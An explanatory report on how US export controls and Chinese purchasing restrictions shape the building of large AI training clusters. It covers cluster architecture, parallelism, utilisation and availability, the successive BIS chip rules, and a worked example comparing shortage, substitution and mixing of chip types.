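# How export controls and mismatched hardware affect the building of large AI training clusters

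## What a training cluster is and which parts must match

A training cluster is a group of specialised chips, from a few hundred to more than 100,000, connected by fast networks so that they can train one artificial intelligence (AI) model together. The chips are called accelerators because they speed up the arithmetic on which AI models depend. Examples are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia and the Ascend processors of the Chinese company Huawei. Companies have mostly built clusters from one type of accelerator, with links and software from the same supplier. Export controls are government rules that require a licence to sell, ship or in some cases rent out controlled technology to certain buyers. They can prevent buyers, most often Chinese ones, from obtaining such a complete system. These buyers can instead combine parts from several suppliers or switch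 to another supplier's complete system. The effect of either choice on speed, cost and completion date depends on which parts of a cluster work only with parts from the same maker.

### From the chip to the training framework

The innermost part of a cluster is the accelerator, a chip that multiplies large matrices of numbers. High-bandwidth memory in the same package holds those numbers, including the model's parameters (the values that training adjusts). An Nvidia B200 has 192 gigabytes of this memory. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the cluster-management software company Lablup, describes a cluster of 504 B200s that trained a model of 102 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters alone fill about 204 gigabytes, so the model does not fit on one chip even before training begins. Using many chips also shortens training. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues estimated in *Efficient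 Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) that training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, would take about 288 years on a single Nvidia V100.

Accelerators are sold in servers, usually eight to a server, together with ordinary processors (CPUs). Very fast links join the chips within a server. In B200 servers, Nvidia's NVLink carries 1.8 terabytes per second to and from each chip, or 900 gigabytes per second each way. That is eighteen times the speed of the connection to other servers, which carries 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second per chip each way. Huawei has extended its fast links across many servers. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, describe a "supernode" of 384 Ascend 910 chips in 48 servers, all on one fast network called Unified Bus. They report that, by Huawei's own measurement,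 bandwidth between servers is less than 3 per cent below bandwidth within one.

The wider network connecting servers or supernodes relies on remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card read or write memory in another machine without passing the data through that machine's CPU. Two kinds of network offer RDMA, InfiniBand and Ethernet with an addition called RoCE. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used both for its Llama 3 models and tuned the two networks to equivalent performance. Delay still increases with distance. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the network Meta later built for more than 100,000 GPUs, the delay between chips in different racks was 7 times the delay within a rack, and the delay between buildings was 30 times the delay within a rack.

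Three layers of software run on this hardware. The communication library moves data between chips and combines it on the way. Its characteristic operation is the all-reduce, in which every chip contributes a list of numbers and receives the sum of all the lists. Nvidia's library, NCCL, detects how NVLink and the other connections join the chips and routes data over them in rings or trees, as *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) explains. The chip maker's software platform, CUDA for Nvidia and CANN for Huawei, contains the driver, the runtime that starts and schedules work, and libraries of ready-made operations such as matrix multiplication. The top layer is the training framework, usually PyTorch, in which researchers write the model.

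### One step of training

Training repeats one short step many times. In the forward pass, each chip takes its share of a batch of text and computes predictions layer by layer. The backward pass then computes a gradient, which describes how a small change in each parameter would alter the error. The chips exchange and sum their gradients, and each applies the same correction to its parameters. No chip can begin the next step with correct parameters until that sum is complete, so one slow server delays all the others.

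A slow component often delays jobs even in clusters where nobody has mixed suppliers on purpose. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs in which 59 per cent of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had a component that slowed down without failing. Those jobs finished about 35 per cent late on average.

The way engineers divide the model determines how much data the chips exchange and when. A four-layer model on eight chips is enough to show the three common methods.

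In data parallelism, every chip holds a full copy of the model and works on one eighth of the batch. The copies communicate once per step, when an all-reduce sums their gradients. This works only if the model fits on one chip.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer's matrices across chips. If two chips each hold half of every matrix, they must combine their partial results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. The chips can do little else while they exchange these results, so engineers usually keep tensor parallelism within a server, where the links are fastest.

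Pipeline parallelism cuts between layers. One group of chips holds layers 1 and 2, another holds layers 3 and 4, and the first group passes its results to the second. Only that handover crosses the boundary, so a slower link will do. The price is idle time, since the second group has nothing to work on at the start of a batch. Engineers therefore split the batch into microbatches and feed them through one after another. With *p* stages and *m* microbatches, Narayanan and colleagues give the idle time as a fraction of the useful computing time:

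idle fraction = (*p* − 1) ÷ *m*

Large jobs combine the methods, and the number of chips is the product of the three group sizes, which in the example is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Chips 1 and 2 share layers 1 and 2, chips 3 and 4 share layers 3 and 4, and chips 5 to 8 hold a second copy arranged the same way. If each copy receives four microbatches, the idle fraction is (2 − 1) ÷ 4, so idle time adds a quarter to the computing time. With one microbatch the fraction would be 1, and the chips would be idle for half of every step. The formula assumes that all stages take equally long, which is easy to arrange when all the chips are alike.

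For the largest Llama 3 model, Meta used group sizes of 8 for tensor parallelism, 16 for pipeline parallelism and 128 for data parallelism, which multiply to 16,384 GPUs. It kept tensor parallelism within the eight-GPU server and ran data parallelism over the longest distances, because exchanging gradients can largely overlap with computing. In experiments by Narayanan and colleagues, bad combinations of tensor and pipeline parallelism cut throughput by up to half on identical hardware.

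### Utilisation and availability

Two ratios measure how much of a cluster's nominal power reaches the model. Utilisation is the share of theoretical peak arithmetic that goes into training:

utilisation = (tokens per second × operations per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the operations per token (a word or part of a word) at roughly six times the number of parameters, plus a term that grows with the length of the text. It suggests a target utilization above 40 per cent of peak arithmetic. Meta reached 43 per cent on 8,192 GPUs, but this fell to 41 per cent on 16,384 because each copy of the model had a smaller share of the batch. Monitoring software often uses "utilization" for a different measure. On the B200 cluster, "GPU utilization" stayed above 99 per cent during stable training, but that figure only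 records whether a chip is busy, and a busy chip may be doing far less than its peak arithmetic.

Availability is the share of calendar time in which the cluster works:

availability = hours in which the cluster is working ÷ calendar hours

Faults are routine at this scale. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training, about one every three hours. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a somewhat stricter measure, productive training time divided by the total duration of the job, which also counts time spent repeating work after a failure as lost. It reports 97 per cent for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs, with a recovery system the company built for the purpose. A job can have high utilisation and still do poorly on this second measure, because utilisation leaves out time not spent training on new data. *Optimizing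 Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports that the largest models at one operator of advertising models spent only 50 to 60 per cent of total job time training on new data.

The length of a training run equals the total operations divided by the product of the number of chips, the peak speed of each, utilisation and availability. The largest Llama 3 model needed 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and each GPU delivered about 400 trillion per second. At that rate, 16,384 GPUs need about 67 days without interruption. At 30 per cent utilisation instead of 41, the run would have taken about 92 days, and availability of 90 per cent would have added ten more.

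### Why one supplier usually provides most layers

The layers depend on one another's internal details. A communication library such as NCCL contains code that runs on the accelerator, so its developers must know the chip, its memory and its links. Only the supplier can tune the chip, links and library together. *HetCCL* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes NCCL and AMD's equivalent, RCCL, as fast but locked to one vendor. It also notes that buyers receive accelerators as integrated servers, so the chips within a server are always alike and chips of different makes can connect only over the network between servers.

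Huawei has answered Nvidia's stack with a parallel one.

| Layer | Nvidia | Huawei | Shared between suppliers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | H100, B200 | Ascend 910 | No |
| Links within a server or supernode | NVLink | Unified Bus | No |
| Network between servers | InfiniBand or RoCE | RoCE | Yes, through RDMA |
| Communication library | NCCL | HCCL | No |
| Software platform | CUDA | CANN | No |
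| Training framework | PyTorch | PyTorch with an adapter, or Huawei's MindSpore | Yes, through PyTorch |

The two suppliers' systems share two interfaces, PyTorch at the top of the software stack and RDMA at the outer edge of the server. A PyTorch program can run on either supplier's chips, and RDMA can carry bytes between them. But each supplier's communication library works only among its own chips, so an all-reduce across both needs additional software. Even the shared interfaces allow some differences. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *H2*, point out that two makers' versions of the same PyTorch operation may add numbers in a different order and so return slightly different results.

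A very large buyer can replace some of the supplier's layers. Meta wrote its own communication library, NCCLX, and Si and colleagues report that it cut the time of a Llama 4 training step by up to 12 per cent. But Meta started from NCCL's code and kept CUDA underneath. This is evidence that a skilled customer can improve one supplier's system, which is a smaller task than joining two suppliers' systems.

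### The stages of a build

Between the decision to buy a cluster and a trained model lie seven stages:

1. Order: the buyer chooses a supplier and signs a contract, in public purchases after a published request for bids.
2. Delivery: the chips, servers and network equipment arrive, often in batches.
3. Installation: technicians mount the servers and connect power, cooling and cables.
4. Network testing: engineers measure every link, then run all-reduces over growing numbers of servers.
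5. Software preparation: engineers settle on versions of driver, libraries and framework that work together, and adapt and tune the training program.
6. Acceptance: the buyer confirms that the delivered system performs as the contract requires.
7. First full training run: the whole cluster works on one model.

The stages overlap, since software work can start on the first few servers while the rest are still in transit. A missing licence or a chip shortage delays the order or the delivery. Mismatched parts cause problems mainly from network testing onwards.

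All-Nvidia systems often have trouble at those later stages too, so the delay from mixing hardware should be measured against a baseline well above zero. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) reports that, in a test of small desktop machines, the software as shipped did not set up the RDMA network. NCCL fell back to TCP, the ordinary internet protocol, and the jobs ran more slowly. The B200 cluster had trouble during software preparation. Triton, a tool that compiles operations for the chip, did not yet support the version of CUDA that the new hardware used, and throughput fell by 22 per cent when the job grew from 16 servers to 60, until engineers changed how they divided the model.

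The hardest fault to find on that cluster did not appear in early tests on two to four servers, but with 60 servers the job took more than eight hours to load its data and start. Five organisations compared measurements and traced the cause to the storage system, which was designed for long continuous requests but was receiving many small scattered ones. The repair cut the start-up time to less than eight minutes. An acceptance test on only a few servers would have missed the problem, which would then have delayed the first full run.

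New hardware also fails more often. The Salamandra language models began training on a cluster that had not yet entered regular service, and *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) gives this as a reason to expect more faulty GPUs and more pauses for maintenance and performance tests. Spare servers help because a large job needs all its machines at once. The B200 cluster had 63 servers for a job that used 60, and its scheduler would not start the job with only 59 available.

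## The export rules and purchasing bans that narrow a buyer's choice

Two governments restrict what a Chinese buyer can order. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell its most capable AI chips to China, and it has changed the criteria for which chips are covered several times. The Chinese government has pressed companies to buy domestic chips and, according to press reports, in late 2025 told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign ones. The American rules are public and give exact thresholds, but most of the Chinese measures are known only from journalists citing unnamed people, so their wording and scope are less certain.

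### How the American rules sort chips and buyers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need a licence and how it will treat applications. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses an application unless the applicant shows why it should make an exception. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its merits. The strictest rules apply to Macau and to Country Group D:5, a list of countries under American arms embargoes that includes China. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), BIS has also required a licence since late 2023 for controlled chips going anywhere in the world to a company that is headquartered in one of those places or whose ultimate parent is. Controlled chips going to a Chinese company's own data centre in Malaysia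 therefore still need a licence.

BIS measures a chip's power mainly by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × length in bits of the numbers

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The newer H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

| Date | Measure | Test or scope | Effect on a Chinese buyer |
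|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US chip rule | TPP of at least 4,800 and links of at least 600 GB/s | Lost the A100 and H100; could buy the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | US chip rule, revised | TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with high performance density | Lost the A800 and H800; could buy the H20 |
| December 2024 | US rules on memory and chipmaking tools | High-bandwidth memory; equipment for advanced chips | Fewer Chinese substitutes |
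| April 2025 | US licence requirement for the H20 | Memory bandwidth and link speed of the H20 | Lost the H20 until licences resumed in August |
| August–September 2025 | Chinese pressure against Nvidia chips (reported) | H20, RTX Pro 6000D | Large companies told to avoid or stop orders |
| November 2025 | Chinese order on data centres with state funding (reported) | All foreign AI chips | Domestic chips only, with exceptions for advanced projects |
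| January 2026 | US licensing route for the H200 | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | Could apply for the H200 |
| November 2026 | US rule on remote access | More than 12,000,000 TPP in total | Lost large rented clusters abroad, unless licensed |

### The A800 and H800

The October 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that reached both the computing and the interconnect thresholds, so a chip that fell below either one could be exported without a licence. Nvidia kept its chips' computing performance and slowed the links between them. The A800 was an A100 with its NVLink bandwidth reduced from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was an H100 with its bandwidth reduced from 900 to 400. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which trained its models on H800s, gives the same figures for that chip.

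Slower links affect tensor parallelism most because it constantly exchanges data between the chips in a server. If eight H100s spend 10 milliseconds of a 100-millisecond step on these exchanges, H800s would take 900 ÷ 400 = 2.25 times as long on them, and the step would take 112.5 milliseconds. A utilisation of 41 per cent would fall to about 36. Traffic between servers does not use NVLink, so it is not slowed.

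DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and designed the training around the chip's reduced NVLink speed. It used no tensor parallelism and split the model into 16 pipeline stages. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, that sit on different servers. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers. A token's data could then cross the network once for each server and spread to the right chips over NVLink, which was still about three times as fast as the network.

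Clusters built with the A800 or H800 still used one chip from one supplier, and NCCL and CUDA ran on them as they did on other Nvidia chips. The first rule made clusters somewhat slower and required a good deal of extra engineering, but it did not force buyers to combine parts from different makers.

### The 2023 rule and the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this route in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now required a licence, whatever its link speed. The A800 and H800 had the same TPP as the A100 and H100, so they came under control too. The rule was due to take effect on 17 November, but Nvidia told investors that the government had applied the requirement to its chips on 23 October, six days after the announcement. Buyers awaiting deliveries had almost no time to receive them.

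The revised rule added a second test, performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. BIS wanted to stop buyers from replacing a few large chips with many small ones. An H100 has an area of about 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19. A chip with a quarter of the area and a quarter of the TPP would have a TPP under 4,000 and avoid control under the first test, although four of them would match an H100. The rule would still control it because its density would be about 19, and the second test covers any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls the range below those limits a grey zone, where the seller must notify BIS before exporting. The zone begins at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

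Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just below these limits, with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9. Unlike the H800, it kept the H100's full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second but had only about 15 per cent of the H100's peak arithmetic. Its memory was faster than the H100's. The H20 therefore suited running finished models, which depends heavily on memory speed, but training required many more chips. Matching the 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3 would take about 110,000 H20s at the same utilisation, along with more servers, cables and faults.

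In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export licence too. Nvidia told investors that the requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two, which were the chip's strengths. A buyer who had planned a cluster around the H20 in March could not have known in May whether the remaining chips would arrive. In July Nvidia said that officials had assured it of licences, and in August President Donald Trump confirmed an arrangement for the company to hand over 15 per cent of the revenue.

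### The licensing route for the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, to approved customers in China, and that the government would take 25 per cent of the sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security turned the announcement into a rule on 15 January 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moves applications from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, at about 15,800 and 4,800, is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X is just below the TPP limit. Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not qualify. Exporters must report a chip's link speed, but the rule does not limit it, so a buyer who obtains H200s gets them with full-speed NVLink.

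The conditions make it hard for a Chinese buyer to predict how many chips will arrive and when. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number that customers in the United States have received for domestic use. The exporter must also certify that the export will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. The quantity and delivery date therefore depend on American demand for the same chip and on how many other Chinese buyers share the quota, neither of which the person planning the cluster can control.

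An independent laboratory in the United States must also test a sample before each shipment leaves. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes denial for the same chips sent from a third country, so chips made and assembled in Asia must go to the United States first to qualify for the easier review. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the government raised tariffs at the same time on chips defined by the same performance thresholds.

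The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips over a network, and the exporter must list remote users from China and seven other places. The rule does not help a Chinese company that wants H200s for its own data centre outside China, because BIS still presumes denial in that case. The agency expected about 100 more licence applications a year because of the change, which suggests a modest number of large transactions.

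### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could still rent chips that they were unable to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as demand moved to neighbouring countries, where data centres supplied computing power to China. The Chinese customers received no hardware, and BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and calls the new rule on remote access a significant exception to it.

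The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026, RIN 0694-AK50) requires a licence for controlled chips when the seller knows that they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China, Macau or another D:5 country access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. A data centre that begins such a service after receiving its chips also needs a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November. The rule went on public display on 16 November and took effect on 19 November.

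Twelve million TPP corresponds to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is small for a training cluster. At the speed Meta reported for Llama 3, 750 H100s would need about four years to train the largest of those models. Lablup's cluster of 504 B200s would exceed the limit by about 50%. A company can still rent enough chips below the threshold to adapt an existing model or train a small one, but not enough to train a large new model in a useful time.

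The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sites count as linked when a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one whole. It advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers. On this wording, a Chinese company might rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. It could run separate jobs at each site but could not train one model across them, because connecting the sites to do so would make them linked.

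Even this reading may be too generous. AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a Chinese law firm's guide to the rule's scope, notes that the text doesn't say whether to count each customer's access separately or add up all the affected customers at a data centre. If they are added up, eight unrelated Chinese companies with 100 H100s each would together put the operator over the limit. The firm's list of covered chips includes the A800 and H800, which Nvidia designed to sell in China without a licence.

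Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that the rule also applies when an intermediary uses the chips to train or supply models for a restricted company. The rule excludes commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show to users. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) specifies that the access must serve such a system exclusively and that the operator must file with BIS. An online retailer could not, for example, also train a language model on a large cluster rented under this exclusion.

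Operators who already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. VOA (2026), the American state broadcaster, reports that BIS issued guidance on 1 December requiring some of them to have permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. AnJie Broad stresses that the operator must hold the licence by then, not just have applied for it. A Chinese customer could therefore have a training run stopped on a known date, and moving the run elsewhere takes time even if other chips are available.

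BIS also claims that some of this renting was illegal before November. Its 2023 rule restricted exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and BIS now interprets that phrase to cover chips whose computing power such a company rents. Morrison Foerster regard several of BIS's statements about past arrangements as contestable, and the earlier advice that WilmerHale quote is a strong reason to doubt them. But the risk of a penalty may be enough to make a data-centre operator drop a Chinese customer before a court rules on the question.

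A separate part of the rule now requires a licence to export controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the size of the data centre, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates has its own licence requirement, with an exception for certain approved parties. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) gives 21 December 2026 as the deadline for completing qualifying shipments that were already on their way. Dechert and AnJie Broad, writing on 2 and 3 December, describe the rule as first issued, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise it.

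### Limits on the supply of substitutes

The United States has also tried to limit the chips that Chinese companies could buy instead. Like an Nvidia GPU, an Ascend processor needs high-bandwidth memory and a factory able to make advanced chips. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) describes the December 2024 rules, which added controls on this memory and on equipment for making semiconductors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) presents the rules as a way to impair China's production of advanced chips, including those for AI.

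A Chinese designer might try to have its chips made abroad by a foundry, which manufactures chips to other companies' designs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out further checks for foundries and chip-packaging companies. Under these rules, a foundry must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless it can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule removed two ways of rebutting this presumption when the designer or its ultimate parent is in China or one of many other listed countries. Chinese designers therefore depend on factories in China, which have limited access to the best equipment.

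The US government has blocked Chinese buyers from getting Nvidia's chips, and it has also restricted production of the domestic chips they turn to instead. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing capacity for training.

### China's own restrictions

Chinese officials have often steered purchases through private instructions to companies, a practice called window guidance. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that regulators were discouraging companies from buying the H20 and encouraging them to choose Chinese chips, even though American rules allowed sales of the H20 at the time.

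The pressure increased in 2025, just as Nvidia was about to resume sales. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. In August Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market.

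Such instructions stop new purchases but leave existing chips in use. A company with thousands of Nvidia chips will probably keep them running and add Ascend processors beside them. Each supplier's chips then form their own clusters and run their own jobs. Triolo told VOA that some Chinese developers already train models with both Nvidia and domestic hardware.

The order on data centres with state funding went further. Reuters reported on 5 November 2025, citing people familiar with the matter, that the government had told new projects with any state money to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along. Reuters could not establish whether the guidance applied nationwide or only in some provinces. Most data centres in China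 have received some state support, so even partial application could affect many.

Under the order, a buyer whose project is less than 30 per cent complete has to restart procurement and choose a domestic system. It must sell or write off any Nvidia servers already in the building, and software work done for CUDA loses much of its value. Reuters reported that some projects had stopped before construction began, including one in a north-western province that had planned to use Nvidia chips.

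When a project is more than 30 per cent complete, the buyer cannot settle the design of the rest until officials decide whether it may continue. If they allow the whole project to proceed, the cluster stays uniform. If they let the buyer keep the installed Nvidia chips but forbid further purchases, the same building will hold two incompatible systems. That fragmentation would result from a Chinese rule, without any American licence decision.

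In mid-January 2026, when BIS opened its licensing route for the H200, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had been telling agents that the chip could not enter the country. Two weeks later it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for a few large companies. A private Chinese buyer of H200s has therefore needed permission from both the US and Chinese governments, and either could withhold it after the buyer had designed a cluster around the chip.

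## The difference between shortage, substitution and mixing

A buyer that cannot order the complete system it wants may end up with too few chips, another supplier's system, or a cluster that combines parts from several suppliers. All three can make a training run finish late, but they delay the build at different stages.

In a shortage, the buyer gets too few of the chips it wants or gets them late, which delays the order or the delivery. The chips that do arrive work together normally, so network testing and software preparation take no longer than for any other uniform cluster.

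In substitution, the buyer replaces the whole system, from the chips to the software platform, with one that another supplier designed. The buyer may have to repeat the order stage, but most of the extra time goes into software preparation, because engineers must adapt programs written for the old platform.

Mixing means that parts from several suppliers must work together on the same training run. The parts can include network equipment or software, but the hardest case is a mixed cluster, where chips from different suppliers exchange results at every step. Mixing delays network testing, when engineers first try to make the chips communicate. It also delays software preparation, when they adapt the program to two platforms and divide the model between unequal chips. It can delay acceptance too, because each supplier can blame the other for a fault in the joint system.

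Chips from different suppliers are mixed when they must exchange data during the same step of training. A buyer who keeps each supplier's chips in a separate cluster has a split fleet rather than a mixed one. A developer can also use two suppliers' chips for one model without mixing them, by training it on Nvidia chips, saving the parameters to a file and continuing on Ascend chips.

One buyer can face several of these problems at once, because a substitute may be scarce too. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*, citing a Bloomberg report, says Huawei could need more than a year to fill DeepSeek's order.

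### A buyer with 4,000 chips of one type and 6,000 of another

Training a large base model requires a high-end cluster of about 10,000 chips, according to *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a report on AI computing centres by CAICT, a Chinese government research institute. Suppose a buyer plans such a cluster with 10,000 type A chips, which would train its model in 100 days. It can get only 4,000 of them now, plus 6,000 type B chips from another supplier.

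The result depends on a few numbers, which are invented here for illustration. A type B chip does 60 per cent of the useful work of a type A chip. The missing type A chips will arrive after 180 days. Adapting the software to type B takes 60 days. Joining the two types takes 90 days, during which neither trains, and the joined cluster loses 20 per cent of the combined speed. The training time on the joined cluster is then:

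(10,000 × 100) ÷ [(4,000 + 6,000 × 0.6) × 0.8] ≈ 164 days

| Choice | Planned run finishes | Largest run possible in 100 days of training, as a share of the planned run |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for all 10,000 type A chips | Day 280 | 100% |
| Start on 4,000 type A chips and add the rest on day 180 | Day 208 | 40% at first, 100% from day 180 |
| Run two separate clusters | Day 250, on type A | 40% on type A, 36% on type B |
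| Join the two types | Day 254 | 61% |

Starting the training run on the available chips and adding the rest later gives the earliest finish, provided the missing chips arrive on time. A buyer who depends on export licences cannot count on that. If the missing chips never arrive, the 4,000 available chips still finish the run on day 250.

Separate clusters keep all the computing power in use. Once the type B software is ready, they together do 76 per cent of the work that the planned cluster would have done, but the largest possible run is only 40 per cent of the planned size. Joining the chips raises the largest possible run to 61 per cent but lowers the total work to 61 per cent. Joining them is therefore a poor choice for a company with many medium-sized jobs, but may be a good one for a company that wants to train one very large model.

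Joining also takes more time on the first run than on later ones. In the example, the first run finishes four days later than it would on the type A chips alone, because the engineers first spend 90 days joining the hardware. A second run of the same size would take 164 days, compared with 250 on type A alone. The buyer could shorten the first run by training on type A during the 90 days and then moving the run to the joined cluster. It would finish around day 195 if the engineers didn't need some of the type A chips for their tests.

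The assumed loss of 20 per cent matters most. To train faster than the 4,000 type A chips alone, the joined cluster must keep more than 53 per cent (4,000 ÷ 7,600) of the combined speed. In *MemX*, Meng, Sun and Zhu (2026) measured only 35 per cent when they trained a model of 7 billion parameters on chips from two unnamed suppliers. The chips' specifications match those the paper lists for Biren's BR104P and Huawei's Ascend 910B. One supplier's chips reached 70 trillion operations per second alone and the other's reached 86. Joined, they reached 55, less than either achieved separately. If the imaginary buyer's cluster also kept only 35 per cent, its run would take about 376 days. But that percentage comes from a small cluster and from one simple way of dividing the model, which the paper sets out to improve.

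Operators who serve finished models have met a similar loss of performance. The cluster described in *PrismServe* (2025) contains seven types of chip from six suppliers. The paper reports that splitting a model across chips from two suppliers gave only 41 to 43 per cent of the throughput of the fastest single server. Some of that loss comes from using more than one server, since splitting the model across two servers from the same supplier reduced throughput by 24 to 56 per cent. The designers decided that chips of different types should never communicate, which makes the cluster a split fleet.

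Many Chinese teams have used Ascend chips to run finished models and kept their scarce Nvidia chips for large training runs, according to Blablová and Rahman (2025) in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Such a company loses little from incompatibility, but its stock of Nvidia chips limits its largest training run. Others have rented chips instead. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, relays a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on Nvidia clusters in South-East Asia. The American rule of November 2026 has since narrowed this option.

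### Systems that are hard to classify

Replacing Nvidia systems with Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is substitution, because the new cluster is uniform even though it differs from an Nvidia system in almost every layer. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, attribute the system's engineering advantage more to its overall design, including the network, optics and software, than to the chip. The buyer must adapt its programs but does not have to make two suppliers' chips communicate.

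A cluster of substitute chips can be as large as the imaginary buyer's. Quartz (2026) reports that Alibaba and China Telecom opened a data centre in Shaoguan, in southern China, with 10,000 of Alibaba's own Zhenwu chips. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* that JD Cloud and the chip maker Moore Threads plan a cluster ten times as large, using Moore Threads chips.

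China Unicom's data centre in Xining, in western China, is harder to classify. In September 2025 the state broadcaster CCTV reported that the centre held nearly 23,000 Chinese AI chips. According to The Standard's *China spotlights major data center project using domestic chips*, Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, had supplied about 72 per cent of them, and companies including MetaX, Biren and Zhonghao Xinying the rest. China Unicom planned to buy from three more suppliers.

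The purchases suggest that the data centre's chips, which come from seven or more suppliers, form separate clusters rather than a mixed one. TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head PPU Lands China Unicom Deal, Reportedly Matches NVIDIA H20 Performance* (2025) describes a single order for 1,024 servers with 16,384 T-Head chips, almost all of T-Head's share. That order could form a uniform cluster larger than the one in the example. The T-Head chips make up 72 per cent of the site's chips but provide 54 per cent of its computing power, or 1,945 of 3,579 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second). Joining them to the other chips would be awkward because the others are about twice as powerful on average, if the suppliers counted operations in the same way. Neither account mentions a training run that used more than one supplier's chips.

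A tender open to several winners is also weak evidence of mixing. Global Times' *Can China's chips power its AI boom?* describes a China Telecom tender for about 5,248 servers that up to five suppliers could win. Each winner could deliver a complete cluster to a different place.

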